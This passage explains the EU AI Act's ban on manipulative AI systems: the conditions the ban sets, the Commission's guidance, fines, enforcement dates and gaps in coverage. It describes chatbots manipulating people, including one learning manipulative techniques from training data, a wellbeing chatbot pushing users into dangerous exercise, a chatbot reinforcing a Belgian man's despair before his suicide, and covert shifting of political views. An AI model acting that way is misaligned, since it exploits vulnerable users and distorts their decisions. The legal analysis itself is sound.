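The European Union's AI Act avoids much of this difficulty. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator does not always have to prove intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the wording about effect was added after amendments from the European Parliament.

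The ban applies only if several conditions are all met. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions.

The ban applies only if somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. It covers both the company that develops a chatbot and a business that deploys it, each within its own responsibilities. It does not cover research before a product's release, so a laboratory may study manipulative techniques that it would not be allowed to sell.

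The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and count even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information.

The Commission interprets "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people even if no human intended them to. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. It exempts "merely incidental" behaviour, provided the developer has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely.

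The technique must also aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that result. This means appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator can act before this happens if there are enough signs that it is likely. The regulator usually considers the effect on an average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages to individuals.

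Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. There must also be a plausible link from the technique, through the behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a separate condition.

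The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous amounts of exercise, and its developer has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the developer did not intend that result.

Legal responsibility therefore depends on what the system does, what its designer could have foreseen and what precautions the designer took, rather than on what the designer wanted. Assessing these still takes judgement, but test results and safety records can help. A company also can't avoid responsibility merely by saying that its chatbot learned the behaviour on its own.

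### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two limits. Because the fines are so large, the Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. It is too early to know how strictly they will interpret "significant harm".

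The AI Office can demand technical documentation from the developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. This could give it some of the evidence that outside researchers lack. National authorities supervise most other systems.

Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a system isn't illegal to sell just because it can produce such material. Producing it must be the system's intended purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible result that the developer has failed to prevent with adequate safeguards. A similar test might suit manipulation, although a manipulative conversation is much harder to recognise than a forbidden image.

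### What the ban would miss

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes much of the influence described so far, including the covert selling of novels. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but says the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. European consumer law could still apply, because its test is whether a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a purchase they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can be misleading under that law if a company presents it in a distorting way.

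Another difficulty is harm that builds up over weeks or months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Joshua Krook argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent it. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations in which a chatbot reinforced his despair. The Commission's guidelines recognise cumulative and psychological harm, so such a case could fall under the ban. But it would be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to separate the chatbot's influence from the man's illness and everything else in his life.

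Krook also doubts that labelling chatbots as AI would help, because people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. The Act has required such labels since August 2026. The experiments on labelled messages and sponsored books support his doubt, though they tested opinions and purchases, not emotional dependence.

The ban also focuses on behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a critique of an earlier draft, objected that a system could change what people prefer long before they act on it. For example, a chatbot might gradually make someone more hostile to a political party in the spring, and she might vote against it in the autumn. The Commission now says that distortion can include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, which partly answers the objection. But a regulator would still have to connect the conversations to a decision and show that the decision caused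 significant harm, and it is hard to say what that harm would be when the decision is a vote.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and that parts of it are highly subjective. Some of this is deliberate, because advertising, teaching and health campaigns all try to change what people do, and a ban on everything that has this effect would be unworkable.

The Act also exempts AI systems used for national security. The intelligence agencies that trevor suspects have the most powerful tools could therefore use them for that purpose without breaking Article 5.
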